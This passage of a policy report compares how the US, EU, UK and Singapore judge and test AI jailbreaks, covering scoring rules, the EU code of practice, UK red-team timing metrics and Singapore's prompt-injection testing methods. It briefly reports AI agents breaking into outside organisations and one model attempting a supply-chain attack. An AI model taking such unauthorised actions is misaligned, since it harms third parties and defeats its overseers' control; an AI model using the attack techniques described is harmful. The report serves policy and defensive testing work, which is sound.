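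Two imagined jailbreaks show why that limit is needed. In the first, a sentence posted on a public forum gets a chatbot to write a program that floods a website with traffic. The sentence works for anyone on the first try, but only for this task, and criminals already sell an equally good service. In the second, a specialist team spends months and a lot of money finding a method that removes nearly all of a leading model's cyber safeguards. The method works for both finding vulnerabilities and writing malware, but an expert has to guide the model throughout.

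| | Capability gain | Capability scope | Ease of deployment | Ease of discovery | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website-flooding prompt | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Specialist method | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

A plain sum rates them as equally serious, even though the forum post adds almost nothing to the world's supply of cyberattacks, however many people copy it, and the specialist method could give a well-funded group something it cannot get elsewhere. If the extra harm from a jailbreak is roughly the chance that someone uses it multiplied by the extra damage they could do, then a gain of zero makes the extra harm zero. Addition cannot produce that result, so the framework needs a separate rule for capability gain. Under that rule, the website-flooding prompt falls outside the framework and the developer handles it through its usual policies, while the specialist method cannot be rated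 lowest just because it is hard to find.

The emphasis on gain follows the same logic as "marginal risk" in NIST's draft guidance on misuse, and it means that a jailbreak's rating changes over time. Anthropic's July draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell before it was known would have been serious, but one that gets a model to find it today scores zero because every security scanner already detects it.

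A moving baseline is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous AI has become. If a freely downloadable model becomes able to write excellent malware, jailbreaks that extract equally good malware from closed models will score zero, even though nobody is safer. The rule also benefits the companies that wrote the framework, because showing that other models can do the same thing is almost a complete defence.

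Anthropic's draft treated the calculated rating as a minimum, which would have helped guard against a low score here. Assessors could raise the rating, for example when a narrow jailbreak had produced a new and critical vulnerability in common software, but they could not lower it. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the draft gave its highest rating to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks.

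For the Amazon report, the Forum's scale would have shown that the two sides disagreed about the capability gain, but not which side was right. Anthropic's account would put the gain at zero, while the government's, in which the technique gave Fable 5 Mythos-level abilities, would presumably put it at three. Someone would still have had to run the tests, and the companies and officials involved would have had to trust the result. FAR.AI offers one independent check. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models. The tests include help with chemical and biological attacks, which the Forum's framework leaves out.

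### What Congress could change

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill already before Congress in June 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access to items that export rules cover. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS lacked this power when Lutnick used it. If the bill passed, the Commerce Department would have a much better answer to the objection that a chatbot's reply is not an export. The department would still have to show that the model itself is an item the rules cover, which Mayer Brown calls a novel claim.

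The bill would give an order like the June one a firmer legal basis, but authority over remote access does not provide a method for judging a jailbreak. Export licensing deals with who may have an item and where they are. A law that replaced the improvised process would need to specify who reproduces a jailbreak, how bad it must be before the government steps in, and how long the developer has to repair it. Anthropic wants such rules in binding regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. The June executive order cannot provide the power to enforce them because it is voluntary.

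BIS could make its rules clearer without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS use a holding category for newly identified technologies to publish a control specifying which technical features of a model concern it. Developers could then check a model against that description before release, and a company with foreign customers would have some warning that its service might need a licence.

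## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models

The European Union's 27 member states share one law on AI, the AI Act, which foreign developers must meet to sell there. A company from any country counts as the "provider" of a general-purpose model once it makes that model available in the EU, whether through a download, a cloud service or another firm's app. According to the *General FAQ* of the European Commission, the EU's executive, providers based outside the EU usually have to appoint a representative there before doing so. The Commission's AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models.

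### Rules for uses and rules for models

One part of the Act sorts uses of AI by risk and bans a few outright. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, will have to meet detailed requirements, but Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed these to December 2027 and August 2028. Chatbots only have to identify themselves as machines.

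A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It sets extra duties for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model does not belong in it. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to the class.

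The provider of such a model must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft. These duties apply even if the provider publishes the weights.

In the example of the retailer's jailbroken chatbot, the duties for models with systemic risk fall on the developer that supplied the model. A person who downloads an open-weight model and trains away its refusals would almost certainly not have these duties, because the Commission counts someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes far less.

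### From a list of risks to a release decision

The Act states these duties broadly, and a voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that chapter with a statement from the chairs who led the drafting.

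A signatory first identifies the risks. Under Measure 2.1, everyone must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

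To find further risks, the signatory lists possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, drawing on past incidents, similar models and information from the AI Office. It then keeps the risks that are specific to the most advanced capabilities, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. The first condition excludes many risks. For example, bad advice about medicines could injure many people, but a provider could argue that this risk doesn't qualify because much weaker models give equally bad advice.

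Under Commitment 3, which covers risk analysis, the signatory develops scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "unlikely". Testers must draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could. Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless the signatory looks for qualified evaluators and finds none, or the model is no riskier than one the signatory has already assessed.

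The signatory then decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a signatory might define one tier as finding common flaws in small programs and the next as breaking into a company's network unaided. The signatory must describe the safeguards each tier requires and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Measure 4.2 allows the signatory to proceed only if that risk is acceptable.

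To mitigate risks, signatories commit to safeguards against harmful behaviour, such as filtered training data and staged access (Commitment 5), and to security against theft (Commitment 6). Under Commitment 7, they send the AI Office a Model Report with their reasoning and test results by the time they release the model, but they do not have to wait for approval before releasing it.

### Where jailbreaks come in

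The chapter lists jailbreaking, as "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", among the sources that can make a risk worse, not among the four risks themselves. The main requirement, in Measure 5.1, is that safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Appendix 3.3 requires model evaluations to check this, and the safety margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for attackers who still get around the safeguards.

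The code treats a jailbreak mainly as a test that safeguards must pass. A jailbreak that produces only rude text creates no duties. The more a release decision relies on the safeguards, the more testing they need. A model that could not help design a nerve agent even without its refusals needs little jailbreak testing for that risk. NIST's draft guidance on misuse contains similar reasoning.

Measure 5.1 also requires signatories to consider how they release a model. The developer of an open-weight model could hardly rely on refusals and would probably have to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability.

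The code does not define "sufficiently robust" with an attack success rate, a number of attempts or a judge, but it does require evaluations to be reproducible. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory must explain how it ran and scored them and provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can therefore see the choices behind a success rate. Under Measure 10.2, the public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

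### A jailbreak found after release

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a released model write working attacks on hospital software. Measure 3.5 requires the developer to monitor the model after release and suggests bug bounties and reporting channels, so the researcher should have somewhere to send the finding. The measure also requires the developer to give some independent evaluators free access. If the researcher is one of them and follows the disclosure rules, the developer must not retaliate. It also must not delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

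The developer must then check whether its original justification for releasing the model still holds. It no longer does if the developer had argued that the model could write such attacks but the safeguards would prevent it. Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report, and Measure 1.2 requires the developer to repeat the full assessment. If the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to add safeguards, assess the model again and, where necessary, restrict or withdraw it. The developer must update the report within a "reasonable amount of time" and, under Measure 7.7, share the updated report with the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update. Because of the jailbreak, the developer may also need to review its whole safety framework under Measure 1.3.

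A jailbreak of one model may also affect others, because Appendix 2 lets a developer skip some work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. If the jailbreak shows that the older model's risks are not acceptable, the developer has six months to find another model for comparison or do the work it skipped, which is a long time to rely on a failed comparison.

Nobody has been hurt yet, so the jailbreak is probably a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation that could have led to a serious incident but did not. A near miss can trigger the reassessment but has no reporting deadline of its own. If criminals use the jailbreak and cause serious harm, Measure 9.3 sets reporting deadlines that start when the developer learns its model was involved.

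| Result | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer can explain which inputs were used and how the safeguards failed in later updates, due at least every four weeks, or in a final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Office could therefore know about an attack on a hospital for weeks before it learns exactly how the jailbreak worked.

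This procedure is much clearer than the one the US Commerce Department improvised in June 2026. But the developer is the first to judge how serious the jailbreak is, and the code has no severity scale.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The list includes no Chinese developer.

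Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, who complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The code is more detailed than the Act, for example on outside evaluators' access. But refusing to sign does not exempt Meta from the Act, which requires adversarial testing of models with systemic risk. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

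Signing the code brings modest advantages. For signatories, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. The Commission must also take their commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

In their statement, the drafters call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. CSET also thought it might shape expectations outside Europe. Most of the leading models it covers are American, though, so for now it sets terms for foreign products more than it promotes European ones.

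### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can demand documents under the Act's Article 91 (European Commission's *Article 91*) and evaluate a model itself under Article 92. Its strongest power is to request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model, or withdraw or recall it (European Commission's *Article 93*), though a recall would not reach downloaded copies of an open-weight model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *Article 101*).

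The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

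Later requests concerned two cases from the summer: the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

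Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not fined either company.

A case might depend on the Act's exemption for research. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that the exemption covers testing, while Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission's summary of the duties supports the second view, since it includes risks that arise from a model's development. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle this. Neither case involved a jailbreak, so the Commission has yet to show how strictly it will interpret "sufficiently robust".

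### Thresholds that developers set themselves

Two developers with equally capable models could define their tiers differently, make opposite decisions about release and both claim to follow the code. The developer with the looser tiers would get to market first. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results.

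The drafters defend their approach only in general terms. The chapter's recitals describe AI safety as an evolving challenge, call for effort in proportion to the risk and encourage developers to improve on current methods. The chairs' statement mentions "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but does not specify them.

The chairs' best argument may be about the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. The threshold covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but the chairs cite estimates that it will cover hundreds within a few years. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. A fixed limit on dangerous capabilities could have become outdated just as quickly.

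This is a good reason to revise thresholds often, but it does not mean developers should set them. The AI Office could publish minimum tiers and update them, and the chairs recommended reviewing the code regularly, for example every two years.

Developers must justify their tiers to the AI Office and, under Measure 1.3, record how and why they loosen any of them. These checks depend on officials who can tell when a justification is weak. The chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and complained that Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulation to enforce, was better at recruiting experts.

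A common minimum standard would sensibly start with resistance to jailbreaks. Once a model is on the market, the AI Office can try to jailbreak it itself and compare the results with the developer's report.

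## The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

The United Kingdom relies more on a government team that attacks AI models and reports its findings to their developers than on a published list of AI risks. The team works at the AI Security Institute (AISI), in the technology department. According to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, the institute does not approve or ban models. Developers choose whether to give it access.

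### Remit and resources

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, when the government renamed it and narrowed its remit to serious risks that affect security, such as weapons and cyberattacks. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

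AISI's remit is still fairly broad. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous AI, loss of control, safeguards, and effects on society such as political persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots. This is more a research programme than a risk taxonomy, since it assigns no duties. Jailbreaks come under safeguards, which AISI tests separately from a model's capabilities.

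The institute has roughly 100 staff, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The Associated Press' comparison with the American centre implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, so the £360 million presumably covers several years. Most staff can earn up to £145,000, and many turned down much higher pay from AI companies.

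AISI has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). By the end of 2025 it had studied more than 30 leading systems. Its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models, but they sometimes see the safeguards in considerable detail. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of models without some guardrails, and the written reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations.

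Voluntary access can also depend on a foreign government. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* reports that in September 2026 President Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their latest models with British testers until American laboratories had tested them. The British government negotiated with the White House, and by October AISI again had pre-release access to major American models.

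Britain has few leading models of its own to promote, so the main benefit it gets from the institute is influence. Reuters quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, saying that many countries wanted to learn from AISI after it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026. AISI also belongs to an international network that runs joint tests.

### How AISI evaluates safeguards

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step process for developers.

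The developer first turns a rule for users into a requirement for its safeguards. For the retailer's chatbot, "users may not create malware" might become "safeguards must prevent a customer with no programming experience from obtaining working ransomware". AISI advises developers to state which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them, because a safeguard that stops this customer might not stop a professional hacker.

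The developer then lists its safeguards. System safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, stop users from getting harmful output. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep attackers from using the model. Maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new jailbreaks appear.

The next step is to gather evidence, which can include red teaming, fixed sets of test questions and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. The developer also plans regular retests, since a new jailbreak can invalidate earlier results. Finally, it explains in writing why the evidence and the plan are sufficient, asks outsiders to criticize this explanation, and ideally publishes a version without sensitive details.

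AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* followed in May 2025 with an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A safety case helps a developer connect its test results to a decision. The developer still writes the requirement and decides whether it has been met, much as under the EU's code of practice. Sunak told the New York Times, in an article the Indian Express republished, that companies can't be left to "mark their own homework", but this part of the guidance leaves much of the assessment to them.

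AISI's red team provides an outside check by looking for universal jailbreaks. A successful jailbreak must reliably extract forbidden information that is about as accurate as what a similar model without safeguards would give. A jailbreak that gets the model to comply but makes its answers useless does not count. The team records how much expert time it needed, reports the jailbreak to the developer, and attacks again after the developer has tried to fix the safeguards.

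OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this work on safeguards against biological misuse, from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI retrained some classifiers and fixed product settings that had let harmful inputs or outputs through without triggering moderation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak by government testers, because patching that jailbreak alone would have left the underlying weakness in place.

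Both companies have an interest in making the collaboration sound productive. Still, AISI agrees with OpenAI that the safeguards became substantially stronger, and the companies' accounts describe quite specific failures.

### How long a jailbreak takes

In May 2024 AISI published results for four models, which answered 98% to 100% of harmful questions under simple attacks. These rates were so similar that they could hardly show which models had better safeguards. Newer models have since replaced those four, but AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system in which it has looked for one. It therefore compares systems by how long its experts take to find one.

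The table combines figures from the Trends Report and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the head of AISI's red team. All times are for finding a universal jailbreak.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | About 40 |
| One model, tested on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours | About 30 |
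| Recent models from different developers | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours | About 10 |

The improvement in the first row is real but narrow. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and some companies have built monitoring specifically for it. The field also has fewer harmless uses than many others, so a filter can be strict without annoying too many people. Outside biology, AISI usually found jailbreaks much more easily. Even within a single area, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak.

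AISI attributes the differences between developers mostly to how much effort each puts into its defences, and finds little sign that more capable models are safer by default. It compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attack in a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.097), with scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. This supports the prediction by Wei and colleagues that larger models alone would not solve the problem.

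The same competition shows how a low success rate can be misleading. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 unnamed models and produced over 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model failed, even though only about 3.4% of attempts succeeded.

The 2026 results concern cyberattacks more than biology. In the spring, Davies' team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. OpenAI released its next family of models in July, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked throughout long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to make the model less capable.

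Needing hours to find a jailbreak is an improvement on the ten minutes that Davies reported for areas outside biology in 2025, but the tests are not directly comparable. When testing GPT-5.6, AISI could read the monitoring model's reasoning and immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An ordinary attacker could do neither and would probably need longer.

### What expert hours add

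OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 show the difference between measuring the time experts need to find a jailbreak and measuring an attack success rate. The company spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, an attacker could solve 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, while getting past every safeguard. That rate fell to 0% after OpenAI added further protections. But AISI's experts kept finding other jailbreaks within hours, and expected more testing to turn up similar ones.

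The 0% success rate is useful evidence that OpenAI fixed a known problem. The time experts need to find the next one indicates how hard it is to find, which a success rate for known attacks cannot measure. A government can also use this time to estimate roughly who could find it. A bored teenager may give up after an hour, while a criminal group can easily pay someone for a day's work.

Seven hours is about a day's work, so even the better system in AISI's comparison would not stop a well-funded attacker with the right skills. AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Real attackers also risk being caught while they search for a jailbreak. Late in the 2025 collaboration, developing a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's full system set off many moderation flags, which would probably have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI had switched off bans for AISI, so AISI's hours do not include the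 time an attacker would lose to them.

Expert time measures only the effort needed to find a jailbreak. The ten-minute jailbreak was quick because the testers used a publicly known attack. If someone published the seven-hour jailbreak, the next attacker might need only minutes, at least until the developer repaired the flaw. How quickly developers repair flaws therefore matters too, but AISI's figures do not include it.

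Luck could also explain some of the differences. If two systems are equally hard to jailbreak, and an expert has the same small chance of success in every minute of searching, the probability that one search takes at least *k* times as long as the other is 2/(*k* + 1). This is about 5% for a ratio of 40 and 18% for a ratio of 10. Real searches are less random than this because experts learn as they go. But if each time in the table comes from a single search, the tenfold gap between developers is much weaker evidence of a real difference in difficulty than the fortyfold gap.

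In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once software does most of the searching, expert time may become a less informative measure, and the cost of computing could matter more. Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric" and says his team is working on better ones. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is still no agreed way to judge safeguards or compare them between models.

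The government was less careful with the figures in its press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which described a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But AISI had compared two unnamed systems on biological misuse, and did not say that they came from the same developer. The press release did add that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies.

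### Results without names or powers

AISI doesn't name the models in its published comparisons of jailbreak times because it wants to show trends, not rank developers. Anonymity also probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and naming the models would show criminals which one to try first. But a hospital choosing between two chatbots cannot find out which one took ten minutes to jailbreak. Developers' own reports fill part of this gap, as OpenAI's did for GPT-5.6, though developers decide how much to publish.

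The GPT-5.6 release also shows the limits of AISI's authority, since it had no power to demand a higher standard or more time. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks AISI had reported, then launched the models even though AISI expected to find more. That may have been reasonable, given Anthropic's point in June that a strict rule on jailbreaks would halt nearly all releases.

In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government is considering using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to improve reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objects that the plans contain no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. She adds that any reporting duty might fall only on operators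 of essential services that suffer an attack, not on AI companies. In that case AISI would still depend on developers to volunteer what they know.

Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm, so a government also has to make sure its testers can contain them. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). In October it described new security measures for its tests and the work that remained.

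### The limits of safeguards on open-weight models

Much of this approach does not work for open-weight models, because developers cannot fix copies that have already been downloaded and users can remove the safeguards. In AISI's tests, open-weight models took about as long to jailbreak as the less well-defended closed models.

In its search for lasting protections, AISI reported in October 2026 on removing dangerous data from the training of open-weight protein models. The method was effective and left other abilities largely intact, but its effects might not survive further training by a user. This result is less encouraging than the research on tampering that Bengio and colleagues cite, although protein models differ from language models.

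AISI argues that safeguarding closed models is still useful because it gives defenders time. The most capable models are usually closed, so good safeguards can delay when criminals can get a new ability cheaply. Defenders can use this "adaptation buffer" to repair their systems. In 2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, even perfect safeguards on closed models would give defenders only about that long to prepare.

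## Singapore, Japan and South Korea: testing guides, toolkits and certification

Singapore's government concentrates on AI products, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute mostly tests the models behind them. Singapore publishes guides and free software so that companies can test their own products or hire someone to do it. It presents testing as a way to earn users' trust as well as to prevent harm. Japan takes a similar approach, while South Korea has written safety duties into law.

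### Singapore's framework and toolkits

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes Singapore's technology industry, issued its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI in 2024. The framework has nine dimensions: accountability, data, trusted development and deployment, incident reporting, testing and assurance, security, content provenance, safety research, and AI for the public good. These are mainly things a trustworthy AI industry needs, rather than risks.

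IMDA's detailed guidance on testing is in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (version 1.0, January 2026), which is voluntary and meant for companies that build applications on language models, such as customer-service chatbots and tools that summarise documents. It focuses on testing just before launch, when the filters and other safeguards are already in place.

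Two toolkits accompany the Starter Kit. The first, the AI Verify Testing Framework, is a checklist of good processes under 11 principles. It recommends that organisations "carry out regular tests to evaluate for safety and possible harms", and the Starter Kit explains how. The second, Project Moonshot, is open-source software that runs the tests. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024) reports that it was released as an open beta on 31 May 2024 and combines red teaming with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions).

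Moonshot gives a test run an overall grade from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The user chooses the number of prompts, so a grade means little without that number. An application that fails one prompt in ten has a 35% chance of a perfect score on ten prompts, but almost no chance on a hundred. The tests in AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* follow an earlier draft of the Starter Kit, which had four risks. IMDA added bias as a fifth in the final version.

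### What the Starter Kit tests

| Risk | What testers look for |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Errors about the application's own subject, and invented answers to questions outside it |
| Bias in decision making | Unequal results between groups, or a decision that changes when only a person's attributes change |
| Undesirable content | Output that is socially harmful, illegal or against company policy, and how easily a user can get it |
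| Data leakage | Which sensitive data the application reveals, how often and how easily |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | How well the application resists direct and indirect prompt injection |

For undesirable content and data leakage, testers also check whether the application refuses too much. Weapons and malware have no category of their own. If a customer jailbroke a retailer's chatbot to obtain ransomware, the ransomware would count as undesirable content and the jailbreak as an adversarial prompt.

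The retailer would test for both, since it built the application. This makes sense because the retailer chooses the chatbot's standing instructions, documents and filters, which can all change how safe it is and which the model's developer may never see. But researchers at GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, warn in *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) that testing applications may shift the burden of evaluation away from the companies that develop frontier models.

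IMDA recommends that a company first test the whole application using only its inputs and outputs, as a customer would. If the results are disappointing, the company tests the parts separately to find the fault.

### Jailbreaks as direct prompt injection

IMDA uses "prompt injection" in the broad sense, as NIST does, and classifies jailbreaks as direct prompt injection. It advises companies to test for indirect prompt injection too, because a filter that checks users' messages may miss malicious instructions placed in a document.

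This part of the Starter Kit usefully separates an attack's technique from its goal. The technique is the way the attacker asks, such as role play or an unusual encoding, and the goal is the harm the attacker wants. Testers pair each goal with several techniques of varying difficulty. The retailer's testers might ask the chatbot for ransomware plainly, then within a story, then in another language. Its safeguards are easy to bypass if it refuses only the plain request, and almost absent if it answers all three.

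IMDA also distinguishes between breaking the application's rules and achieving the attacker's goal. For example, a bank's chatbot might break its rules and agree to reveal a customer's card number, but have no access to card numbers. The attack fails, so it does not raise the attack success rate. But the weakness remains, and would matter a great deal if the bank later connected the chatbot to its customer records.

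To test for indirect injection, the company plants harmless-looking documents with hidden instructions where the application will read them. Testers then make ordinary requests that lead the application to those documents. The application passes if it treats the hidden instructions as information and does not follow them.

If an application does badly, IMDA suggests checking whether its input filter missed the attacks or detected them but scored them too low to block. The company can lower the threshold for blocking, but the filter will then block more harmless messages too. Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 90% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages will stop 90 attacks and 999 harmless messages.

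### The pass mark and the assurance pilot

IMDA rejects a universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Each organisation sets its own threshold, much as it does under NIST's guidance.

Goh and colleagues found it similarly hard to define "safe enough". They tested two public-facing government chatbots with 1,600 basic prompts and another 33,600 made by adding attack templates to the basic ones. They suggest treating the first results as a baseline for improvement. They caution that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, and they say a poor score need not prevent a launch if other measures, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely. They aimed the tests at simple or common attacks by an average or reasonably knowledgeable user, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a chatbot could withstand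 a skilled attacker.

Public benchmarks could make results easier to compare, and IMDA recommends some. But when the Starter Kit came out, IMDA was still developing its own benchmarks for Singapore and Southeast Asia, and the industry group MLCommons had published early results from its jailbreak benchmark but not the benchmark itself. IMDA describes the available jailbreak benchmarks mostly as references to adapt, so two companies could both follow the Starter Kit and run quite different tests.

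Much of the Starter Kit's practical advice comes from a trial in which outside specialists did the testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025) describes how the foundation matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places.

In one case, the testing firm Vulcan examined a manufacturer's internal chatbot, which answered employees' questions about confidential products. Guardrails that held in English could fail in Chinese, and role play was the most effective attack. Letting the chatbot look up documents made its answers more relevant but also increased the amount of information it could leak. This is good evidence for testing whole applications, since an English-language test of the underlying model would have missed most of these problems.

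In another case, the company Fourtitude wanted to check how its customer-service chatbots in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia handled race, religion and culture. It wrote 68 questions, and the testing firm AIDX used them to generate 680 adversarial prompts and also applied ten attack techniques. Fourtitude knows its markets, but any sensitive topic it overlooked would probably have been missing from the 680 prompts too.

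### What a crosswalk lets an exporter claim

The Starter Kit contains the beginnings of a crosswalk, a table that matches one framework's requirements to another's. IMDA describes the kit as aligned with parts 1 and 2 of the "measure" function in NIST's framework and generative AI profile. It also names a group of controls in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI.

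IMDA matches the documents only at this broad level. The row below narrows the match to the item most relevant to jailbreaks.

| Singapore's Starter Kit | NIST's generative AI profile |
|---|---|
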